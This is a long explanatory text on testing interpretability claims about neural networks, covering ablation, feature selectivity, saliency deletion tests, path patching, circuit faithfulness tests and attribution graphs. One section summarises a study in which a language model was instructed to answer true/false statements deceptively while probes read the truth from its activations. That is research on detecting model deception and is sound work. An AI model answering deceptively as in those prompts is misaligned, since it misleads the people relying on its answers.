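The two findings are compatible because damage to a single class barely changes overall accuracy. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a loss of 50 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. Accuracy on beagles is the relevant measure for the caption on the beagle photograph. Overall accuracy is a fairer test of the claim that selective units are responsible for the network's performance in general, and the evidence from that test is against the claim.

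Removing one unit at a time can also understate what a type of unit does if several units carry the same information. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) got the same result as Morcos and colleagues for single units, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when many units were removed cumulatively.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network learned to work with them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) addressed this by adding a term to the training objective that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. In a ResNet18 trained on small photographs, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2%. In a ResNet20, the method could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. The paper also notes that a different kind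 of selectivity, for the orientation of edges, did matter in earlier work by Ukita, where removing strongly tuned units hurt accuracy more than removing weakly tuned ones.

Selective units may instead have helped the network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important in the first epochs (passes through the training data). A selective unit in a finished network could therefore be left over from early training, and its heat map would correctly show what the unit responds to even though the unit now has little effect on the output.

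### Making a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the main obstacle to reliable interpretability research is too little emphasis on clear claims that an experiment could refute. They illustrate this with four versions of one idea, from weakest to strongest. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is very weak, because it is unclear what result would count against it. The prediction that a network contains such neurons is testable, but finding some is little evidence that the network relies on them. Predicting that removing them lowers accuracy is better, because it concerns cause and effect. The strongest version predicts how much accuracy will fall, on which inputs, and compared with what.

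A strong claim about the ear channel might be that removing it lowers accuracy by at least 5 points on floppy-eared breeds and by less than 1 point on vehicles, and that it lowers accuracy on those breeds more than removing other channels with the same average activation. If accuracy on the floppy-eared breeds falls by only 0.5 points, the claim is wrong. Leavitt and Morcos would add a rival prediction, that removing a direction made of several channels lowers accuracy more than removing any one of them. If that prediction is right, the network represents ears across channels, and a map of one channel shows only part of the mechanism.

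Even a famous unit is worth testing this way. Radford and colleagues had found a neuron in a language model whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. The neuron's shaded text maps correctly showed what it responded to, but the network didn't need it to detect sentiment.

Leavitt and Morcos's standard is demanding, and a researcher exploring an unfamiliar network can't always predict an effect size. Leavitt and Morcos accept that intuition and pictures are useful for finding hypotheses, but they object to publishing a picture as if it were a test of one.

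### When activity does track function

For some simple features, a map's brightness is a reasonable guide to what a unit does. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) examined features that respond almost exclusively to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan". The researchers removed each feature's contribution to the model's activations wherever the feature was active. They then measured the change in the word's logit, the score the model gives the word before converting scores to probabilities.

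Removing a strongly active feature might affect the output more simply because it changes the model's activations more. The team therefore compared each single-token feature with randomly chosen features from the same autoencoder whose average activations were within a factor of two of its own. Removing the single-token features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the random ones in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of a model with one type of autoencoder.

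In Gemma-2-2B, the team also sorted the single-token features into quarters by activation and compared their damage with that of the controls. On the scale used, 0 means no difference and 1 means that the single-token feature did more damage in every pair. The weakest quarter scored 0.27 to 0.43 and the strongest 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the autoencoder. So these features did more damage than the controls even when weakly active, and the difference grew with activation.

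The controls show that the effect is specific, but they don't rule out other features affecting the output. The team measured every control's effect on the logit for the same word, and there is no particular reason to expect a feature for "Rome" to change the logit for "Manhattan". Typical effects were also very small in some models. The median change was −0.0024 with one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, which makes the word about 0.2% less likely relative to the alternatives, and −0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B, which makes it about 31% less likely.

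Cho and colleagues chose single-token features by looking for output patterns that resembled the embedding of a word, and removing such a pattern may lower the word's logit for geometric reasons alone. When they used the most similar other features they could find as controls, removing the single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine tests, but removing the controls now had a clear effect too. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was −1.91 for single-token features and −1.32 for the controls, so geometry could account for much of the effect in that layer.

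The test measures the logits at the word "Manhattan", where the model is predicting the next word. It therefore mostly shows whether the feature for "Manhattan" makes the model more likely to predict "Manhattan" again. That effect on the output doesn't show that the model uses the feature to answer questions about New York.

A feature's measured importance can also depend on which autoencoder is used. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, both autoencoders the team compared had a feature for "al", as in "et al." Removing it changed the logit by −0.38 with one autoencoder and by −2.72 with the other. A caption about a feature's importance should therefore name the autoencoder as well as the model.

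### Features that read and features that act

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (September 2026) tested directly whether a model uses the information that a probe can read from it. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with instructions to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". A probe on the activations in layer 20 could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, whatever the model replied.

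The team used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to find out which features the probe relied on. They ranked the features by how closely each one's pattern aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the feature. The top hundred features in each ranking shared only 12 features. This is well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that the probe weighted heavily were not among the hundred that the answer was most sensitive to.

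Then they removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped:

| Features removed (16 in each group) | Answers that flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe, combined with activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
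| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing larger groups of features that were high in both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the features best aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also took away more of the activation (13.9% of its size, compared with 5.7%), so a weaker intervention doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped.

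The features that flipped the most answers were chosen by both how strongly they were active and how well they aligned with the probe. In the four-unit example, too, neither the activation nor the weight is enough alone. Choosing features by gradient alone also did poorly, perhaps because a feature can have a large gradient even if its activation is close to zero on most statements.

Tiwari and colleagues studied one layer of one model on a task with two possible answers. The gap was smaller on statements not used to rank the features: ablating the features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for those that only the probe ranked highly. The ablation also did not make the model honest. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features make the model more likely to answer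 "True", so "truth feature" would be a misleading caption for them.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, draw a similar distinction for single features. "Input features" respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, and "output features" have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. They scored features for both roles and found that a feature rarely scored high on both. When they discarded features with low output scores, steering the model by turning up the remaining features worked two to three times as well. A page of shaded examples on Neuronpedia would mainly help a reader find input features.

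This can be reconciled with Cho and colleagues' result that their features respond to a word and also raise its score. Those features are a small and unusual group, chosen because their output patterns resemble words, and a statistically significant effect on a logit can be far too weak to steer a model. Depth probably matters too. In the Gemma models, Cho and colleagues found that removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers often had more than ten times the direct effect on the logit of removing one in the first quarter, while early removals disrupted later layers more.

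### Bright spots with little local content

Some of the brightest spots in heat maps of a transformer have almost nothing to do with the word or image patch they cover. The best-known case is the attention sink. In a language model, attention lets each token collect information from earlier tokens, with weights that must add up to 1. If no earlier token is relevant, the model must still assign all of the weight, and much of it goes to the first few tokens. A heat map of attention will then show a bright stripe over an opening "The", which a reader may mistake for a sign that the word is important.

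In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that models depend on the bright stripe that attention to the first tokens makes in a heat map. They gave Llama-2-13B a long book and let it attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, so the first tokens eventually dropped out. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

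In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern in individual activations. A handful can be up to 100,000 times as large as others. They tend to occur at the first token or at a delimiter such as a full stop, always in the same few units, and their values stay nearly constant whatever the text. In LLaMA2-7B, setting just four of them to zero cut average accuracy on a set of standard tasks from about 69% to 37%, while setting them to their averages had practically no effect.

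The result here depends on the ablation baseline. Zero ablation shows that the model needs these activations, while average ablation shows that they don't need to vary with the text. Together, these results suggest that the activations work like a constant that later layers rely on. Zero ablation alone might lead someone to conclude that the full stop holds essential information about the passage. Clipping the values as uninformative to make a map readable would hide some of the most important activations in the model.

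Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patches in one large vision transformer had activations roughly ten times as large overall as those of the rest. These patches were usually in plain areas where neighboring patches look alike, such as a stretch of sky. Probes trained on their activations were worse at recovering a patch's position or pixels than probes trained on ordinary ones, but better at identifying what the whole image showed. The model seems to reuse patches with little content of their own to store information about the entire image.

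In the beagle photograph, the network could therefore be using a bright spot on the blank wall behind the dog to store the information that the image shows a dog. The spot isn't good evidence that the network relies on the wall itself, but it may not be noise either. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with a few extra tokens that didn't correspond to any part of the image, the bright patches disappeared and the maps became smoother. The storage had moved to the extra tokens, so a clean map from such a model omits the stored information unless the researcher also displays those tokens.

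### Deleting the highlighted region

A saliency map can be tested by deleting part of the input, much as a unit can be tested by ablating it. The deletion test in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) removes the pixels that a map rates highest, a few at a time, and records the probability of the class after each step. The faster the probability falls, the better the map's score.

Suppose the probability of "beagle" starts at 0.9. After the software deletes 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels in the order given by map A, the probability is 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. With map B, it is 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The area under the curve is 0.21 for A and 0.46 for B, so A scores better because the probability fell sooner. An insertion test instead starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-rated pixels first.

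Deleting pixels means replacing them with something, and every replacement has a drawback. Ordinary photographs don't contain flat grey patches, so adding one may lower the probability of "beagle" because the picture looks strange, rather than because the evidence for a beagle is gone. An ear-shaped grey patch also still shows the outline of an ear. Blurring keeps the colour, and software that fills the hole with plausible content may paint in another ear. Deleting a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the photograph, or moving the map to a random position, gives a rough idea of how much the damage itself lowers the probability.

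Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the unnatural images by retraining. They deleted the highest-rated pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the result and measured its accuracy. Even when they deleted 90% of the pixels at random, a retrained ResNet-50 was 63.5% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Deleting the pixels rated highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than deleting pixels at random. Some methods that combine many noisy maps did better.

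Retraining replaces one problem with another, because the new network isn't the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose a classifier recognises beagles by their ears, although the muzzle would have worked equally well. A new network trained on images with the ears deleted learns to use the muzzle and is still accurate. The test would then count the ears as unimportant, even though the original classifier relied on them. This kind of redundancy in photographs could partly explain the poor results for gradients.

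Retraining is the right way to test what information the data contain. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) used it on a network that estimates properties of simulated brain tissue from seven summaries of an electrical signal. The network also learned a "gate" for each summary, a multiplier between 0 and 1 that some researchers read as a measure of importance. In nine training runs, the team compared the gated values with the loss of accuracy when they left out one summary and retrained.

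The two measures consistently disagreed, with average rank correlations of −0.61 and −0.56 for two types of gate. Leaving out the total power of the signal did about five times as much damage as leaving out any other summary, but it ranked last or second to last by gate value. A plot of the gated values would therefore have shown the most useful summary as one of the dimmest. Deshmukh and colleagues don't establish what the gates were tracking. Later layers may have used larger weights to make up for a small multiplier, just as they can for a unit with small activations. The gates were applied to seven numbers rather than to pixels, so the size of the correlation may not carry over to saliency maps.

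### What an attribution cannot reveal

Some questions about a model can't be answered from a saliency map, so better tests can't make every saliency method trustworthy. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if a map's values add up to the change in output, and linear if the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

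A model with one input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be 1, and consider two models:

- Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.2 by the time the input reaches 0.8, then falls back to 1.

Both models' outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in each case. But if the input increases slightly from 1, model A's output rises and model B's falls, assuming each continues in the same direction. Anyone who knows only the attribution would have to predict the same change for both models.

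The theorems extend this to models with many inputs. A neural network can behave in almost any way near a given input and compensate elsewhere, so that the attribution stays the same. Suppose a researcher uses the attribution to decide whether increasing a certain input would raise the output. In the worst case, the chance of saying yes when the answer is yes plus the chance of saying no when the answer is no can't exceed 1, which a coin flip also achieves. Similar limits apply to using an attribution to find out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the grass under a dog, or which input a person should change to get a different decision.

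These theorems concern what a method can guarantee for every network in a flexible class, and a method may work much better on a particular trained network. They don't cover the plain gradient because it isn't complete. The gradient gives the right direction for a tiny change in the examples above, where it is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. But it doesn't show what happens after a larger change, such as covering an ear.

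Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to test whether covering a beagle's ears changes the label, a researcher can take 200 photographs of beagles, make one copy of each with the ears covered and another with an equal area of the back covered, and count how many labels change in each set. This takes 600 runs of the classifier, including 200 on the unaltered photographs. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 10,000 runs on the same photographs, plus a gradient computation for each run, and would not show how many labels change.

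## Testing whether the highlighted units form a circuit

The ear channel and a channel for dogs' heads can both be bright in the beagle photograph because both respond to the same dog. Even a strong correlation between them over thousands of photographs wouldn't show that one feeds into the other.

To call the two channels a circuit is to claim that the ear channel changes the head channel, that this change affects the label through a particular path, and that the circuit can produce the label without the rest of the network. Researchers test these claims by intervening first on the units, then on the connections, and finally on everything outside the proposed circuit.

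### Patching a unit, then a path

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a language model that can complete sentences about where landmarks are. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activation. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

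This doesn't establish a connection between two particular components, because the effect could have travelled through any of the later layers. Path patching changes the activation only where it enters a chosen later component, and every other component still receives the original value. In the beagle example, the researcher would give only the head channel the ear channel's activation from a photograph with the ears covered. If the head channel's activation falls, the ear channel contributes to it.

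*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching and used it to find a circuit in GPT-2 small that is still one of the most studied in any language model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head performs attention separately and adds what it collects to the current position. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences, the logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

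The team worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct path from each head to the logits and then the paths into the heads identified in that first step. The usual heat map of a head shows its attention to each earlier word. The table compares these maps with the patching results.

| Heads | Where attention is brightest | Effect found by intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | "Mary" | Raise the score for "Mary" |
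| 2 Negative Name Movers | "Mary" | Lower the score for "Mary" |
| 4 S-Inhibition heads | The second "John" | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | Varies: "Mary", "John" or both | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |

From the attention maps alone, a reader would probably group the Negative Name Movers with the Name Movers, although they work against each other. Wang and colleagues passed names through each head and checked whether the name was among the five words the head promoted most. The name was in the top five over 95% of the time for all three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then reversed the sign of the output to check whether the name was among the five words each head suppressed most. It was 98% of the time for the Negative Name Movers and 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that the Negative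 Name Movers make the model less confident, which limits its losses when it is wrong.

The S-Inhibition heads are misleading in another way, because they attend to "John" but help the model predict "Mary". When the team patched the paths from these heads to the Name Movers, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

An attention map also doesn't show what a head passes on. Some earlier heads attend from the second "John" to the first, or to the word just after it, but they mainly pass on where the name first occurred rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads. When they changed the position instead, it was at least 88%.

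Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design sentences that should confuse the model. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

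### Keeping the circuit and removing the rest

Researchers test whether a circuit suffices for a behaviour by keeping it and ablating everything else. Wang and colleagues kept 26 heads, each only at certain positions in the sentence, and replaced the other heads' activations with averages from the three-name sentences. The difference between the two names' logits fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance with 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

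This result explains only part of how the model does the task. The researchers kept the layers of neurons between the attention layers, and the model couldn't do the task when they removed all of those layers except the first. The averages also preserve whatever the three-name sentences have in common, including that a name should come next, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John" but not why it expects a name. The model can also prefer "Mary" to "John" without answering "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses this task partly because the circuit is available for comparison, reports that the model answers 79.7% of the paper's prompts correctly.

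A circuit can also score well on the sufficiency test without including every component the model uses. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the Negative and Backup Name Movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so by this measure it did at least as well as the larger circuit. But when they removed all the Name Movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The smaller circuit has no backups, so it can't reproduce this.

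They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares what is left. The 26-head circuit matched the model well when they chose the heads at random or removed one type at a time. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would cause the biggest disagreement, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is missing something that matters under some interventions, and the heads this search found don't fall into an interpretable group.

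Nobody knows exactly why the backups exist. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, which would favor models with backups.

### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example of redundancy. An input X is either 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Both units are active whenever X is 1, so their activation maps are identical.

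If a researcher keeps either A or B and holds the other at zero, the output still equals X for every input. The sufficiency test therefore gives a perfect score to A alone, to B alone and to both together, although only the last describes the network correctly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct answer and leaves A and B tied. No general preference can break this tie, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged.

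Removing one unit at a time doesn't help either. With A at zero, B still produces the right output, and vice versa, so each unit looks unnecessary. Switching a unit on when it would normally be off does work. In the table, a unit outside the proposed circuit stays at zero whatever the researcher tries to set it to.

| | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
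| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the full network in every column. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 gives A the value it would have if X were 1, so this intervention is activation patching.

Suppose the network also has a unit C that copies X but has no connection to the output. C has the same activation map as A and B, and removing it has no effect, just as removing A or B alone has no effect. But switching C on when X is 0 doesn't change the output, while switching on A or B does. This test therefore distinguishes a unit that is only active at the same time from one that is redundant but connected.

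Backup heads are harder to find than A and B because they change their behaviour only when other heads are missing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers studying a large network don't know in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) measured redundancy in a 125-million-parameter language model built with special units that combine two learned signals as "A and B" or "A and not B". This design makes a few of the units readable without a sparse autoencoder. One unit in the first layer separates very common tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing it changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, which corresponds to a change of about 0.1% in the probability of the correct next token.

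The model was nevertheless using the distinction between common tokens and content words. Oskin removed the direction that represents it from the layer's whole output, so that no unit could pass it on. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal length. For another unit, which tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. He concludes that the unit's activity is good evidence that the model is using the feature, although the model doesn't need that unit.

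The ratios don't show how large the damage was, since removing a random direction may do almost no damage. Removing a direction also removes anything else the layer represents along it. The damage was 1.6 times as concentrated at common function words for the first feature and 4.2 times as concentrated at the relevant positions for the sentence-boundary feature, so the evidence for a specific effect is stronger for the second. The results come from one modified model, but they are a good reason to test the feature as well as the unit before concluding that a bright unit is irrelevant.

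### Are random circuits any worse?

A proposed circuit may be faithful to the model only because it contains a large part of the network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore compare proposed circuits with random ones. They represent a model as a graph whose edges connect attention heads and layers of neurons. They build 100 random circuits, each by adding random paths from the input to the output until it has the required number of edges. They then test whether the proposed circuit is more faithful to the model than at least 90% of random circuits.

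The team tested six circuits. Two were in GPT-2 small. One was the circuit for Mary and John, and the other completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Two more came from other small language models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in code documentation. Programmers had compiled the last two circuits into a network's weights, so the correct circuit was known.

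The easiest version of the test to pass compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size. The circuits for names and years passed a much harder version, as they were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. This is good evidence that they aren't arbitrary. But a random circuit of that size can easily break the mechanism. If a mechanism needs 100 edges and a random circuit has a 90% chance of including each one, the chance that it includes all of them is about 0.003%. Beating large random circuits therefore doesn't mean a proposed circuit is nearly perfect.

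Shi and colleagues also applied three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the original model.
- **Minimality:** every edge in the circuit should matter more than most edges from a random path added to it.

The two synthetic circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the circuits for names and years passed none. About 20% of the edges in the name circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

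A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be useful. For example, a circuit with a logit difference 0.01 lower than the model's on every sentence would fail because it would never outperform the model. A pass can also be misleading, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when there is no significant evidence of a problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often circuits with real problems pass.

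Shi and colleagues' results also call into question the common practice of showing that a circuit is necessary by removing it and seeing whether performance falls. When they replaced activations with values from altered sentences, removing the name circuit or the year circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen when they set the activations to zero. Because the damage depends so much on the replacement values, they conclude that the damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

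### Patching that opens an unused path

Patching can also produce the expected answer by a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen when researchers patch a direction, a weighted combination of units, instead of a whole component. Their example is a network with three hidden units that simply outputs its input x:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

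The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, meaning it is always zero on real inputs. The third alone determines the output on those inputs.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activity from a run where it was 5, changing only the direction that combines the first two units equally. The two runs differ in this direction because the first unit is 1 in one and 5 in the other. The patch spreads that difference over both units, so the hidden values become 3, 2 and 1. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The researcher would seem to have found where the network stores its input, although the third unit, which really carries it, hasn't changed.

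Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used an optimisation method to find the direction in a layer of neurons where patching most strongly makes the model act as if the names had come in the other order. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this layer. Makelov and colleagues also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the names, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

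| Patched | Reduction | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the layer had a large effect, but patching the entire layer slightly helped the correct name. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output also eliminated most of the effect. Such disconnected parts exist because the layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. Patching the direction in the residual stream had an effect similar to patching the whole stream, and removing its disconnected part didn't eliminate that effect.

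Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that even directions everyone accepts would fail the removal check. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit also has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

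That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the full component along the remaining direction, which requires rescaling the vector to length 1. The output is then 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 under this procedure, because only one direction can affect a single output. The three-unit network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works, and the results from GPT-2 matter more.

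Wu and colleagues consider those results weak too. Only 4.2% of answers switched, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They often see much higher rates in their own work, such as 85% in one study. They also show that a percentage reduction can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves even though the model's behaviour barely changes. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that several components often contribute to an answer, so one that consistently provides half the required change is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

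That argument is convincing for components that share a signal, but here the whole layer had no such effect. Whether or not the result is called an "illusion", the patch changed the answer through a path that the model barely used on these sentences, so it doesn't support a heat map caption about how the model normally chooses the name.

What counts as an effect also matters in Wu and colleagues' own experiments. They looked for name-order information in the heads of one layer and found that patching any single head never changed the answer as intended. The two S-Inhibition heads in that layer mattered most, but patching both together worked less than 20% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many heads. However, the other heads may outweigh the effect of a patched head, so a head that scores 0% may still carry some of the information. Measuring how far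 each patch shifts the model toward the intended answer would help show whether it does.

### More than one circuit can fit

Even a circuit that passes a well-designed test may have rivals that pass it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list and check every possible explanation. They found that:

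- several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour
- a single circuit could have several interpretations
- interventions supported several different algorithms for the same network
- one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

The last two results are the most troubling for researchers who rely on interventions, because they show that patching can support incompatible explanations. Choosing the smallest faithful circuit doesn't solve this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that selecting for small size and faithfulness still left many incompatible circuits in these networks.

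These networks are tiny, and nobody can list every possible circuit in a large language model. Larger models might have mechanisms that are easier to tell apart, but they also have far more combinations of units, and the backup heads show that some of their pathways are redundant. A researcher who finds one circuit that fits should therefore run the search again with different data, starting points or replacement values. If the searches return different circuits that score equally well, the figure should show the alternatives, or at least mark the connections they share.

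More varied interventions can reduce the number of candidate circuits by exposing wrong predictions. In the two-pathway example, switching on single units left only one candidate. In other cases several can still remain, and a high score for one doesn't rule out an equally high score for another.

### Attribution graphs

Patching every pair of units in a large model would take too many runs. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* and its companion, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, presented a faster way to propose circuits. Their attribution graphs show which features were active on one prompt, as an ordinary heat map of features does, and add arrows for the features' estimated effects on each other and on the answer.

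To build one, the researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute instead of rewriting the activations of one layer. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The steps for a single prompt are then:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights and the scaling factors it uses to normalise activations.
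2. Replace the layers of neurons with the transcoder's features, and hold the recorded values fixed.
3. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a layer's output.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to every later feature and to the answer.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the answer.

With the attention weights and scaling factors fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activation multiplied by the total weight of the paths between them. If the activation is 4 and the total weight is 0.5, the arrow between the features has a value of 2. The values of all the arrows into a feature, plus a constant, then add up to that feature's input. As with contributions to a label, a strongly active feature can have a weak arrow if the total weight is small.

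The error terms make the graph's total match the original model, but they are themselves unexplained. Suppose a feature receives 6 from other features and 4 from error terms. We can trace the 6 back to earlier features and words, but not the 4. If a drawing leaves out the error terms, the feature can seem fully explained when 40% of its input isn't. The caption should state how much of the influence on the answer comes from error terms.

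The cut-off in step 5 determines which nodes the reader sees. The original method ranks nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the answer, and by default keeps enough of them to cover 80% of the total. If one mechanism consists of two features with 30% of the influence each, and another consists of 40 features with 1% each, an 80% cut-off keeps both features of the first mechanism but only 20 of the second, even though the second has 40% of the influence. A 60% cut-off removes the second mechanism entirely.

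Researchers then often group similar features by hand into a single node and name it, for example, "Texas". This makes the graph much easier to read, but it adds another choice that readers can't check from the drawing. The names also have the usual weaknesses of labels based on top-activating examples.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test its predictions by changing features in the original model. In a well-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state on the way to the answer. The graph also has an arrow directly from Dallas to Austin, and the experiment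 doesn't show that the graph includes every route.

A test of this kind is more convincing if it also checks the intermediate steps. Suppressing the Texas features should weaken the features that their arrows lead to, and have less effect on features that the graph doesn't connect to them. If the answer changes only when a researcher pushes a feature to several times its natural activation, the intervention may work through a path that is inactive on ordinary prompts. Random features with similar activations can again serve as controls.

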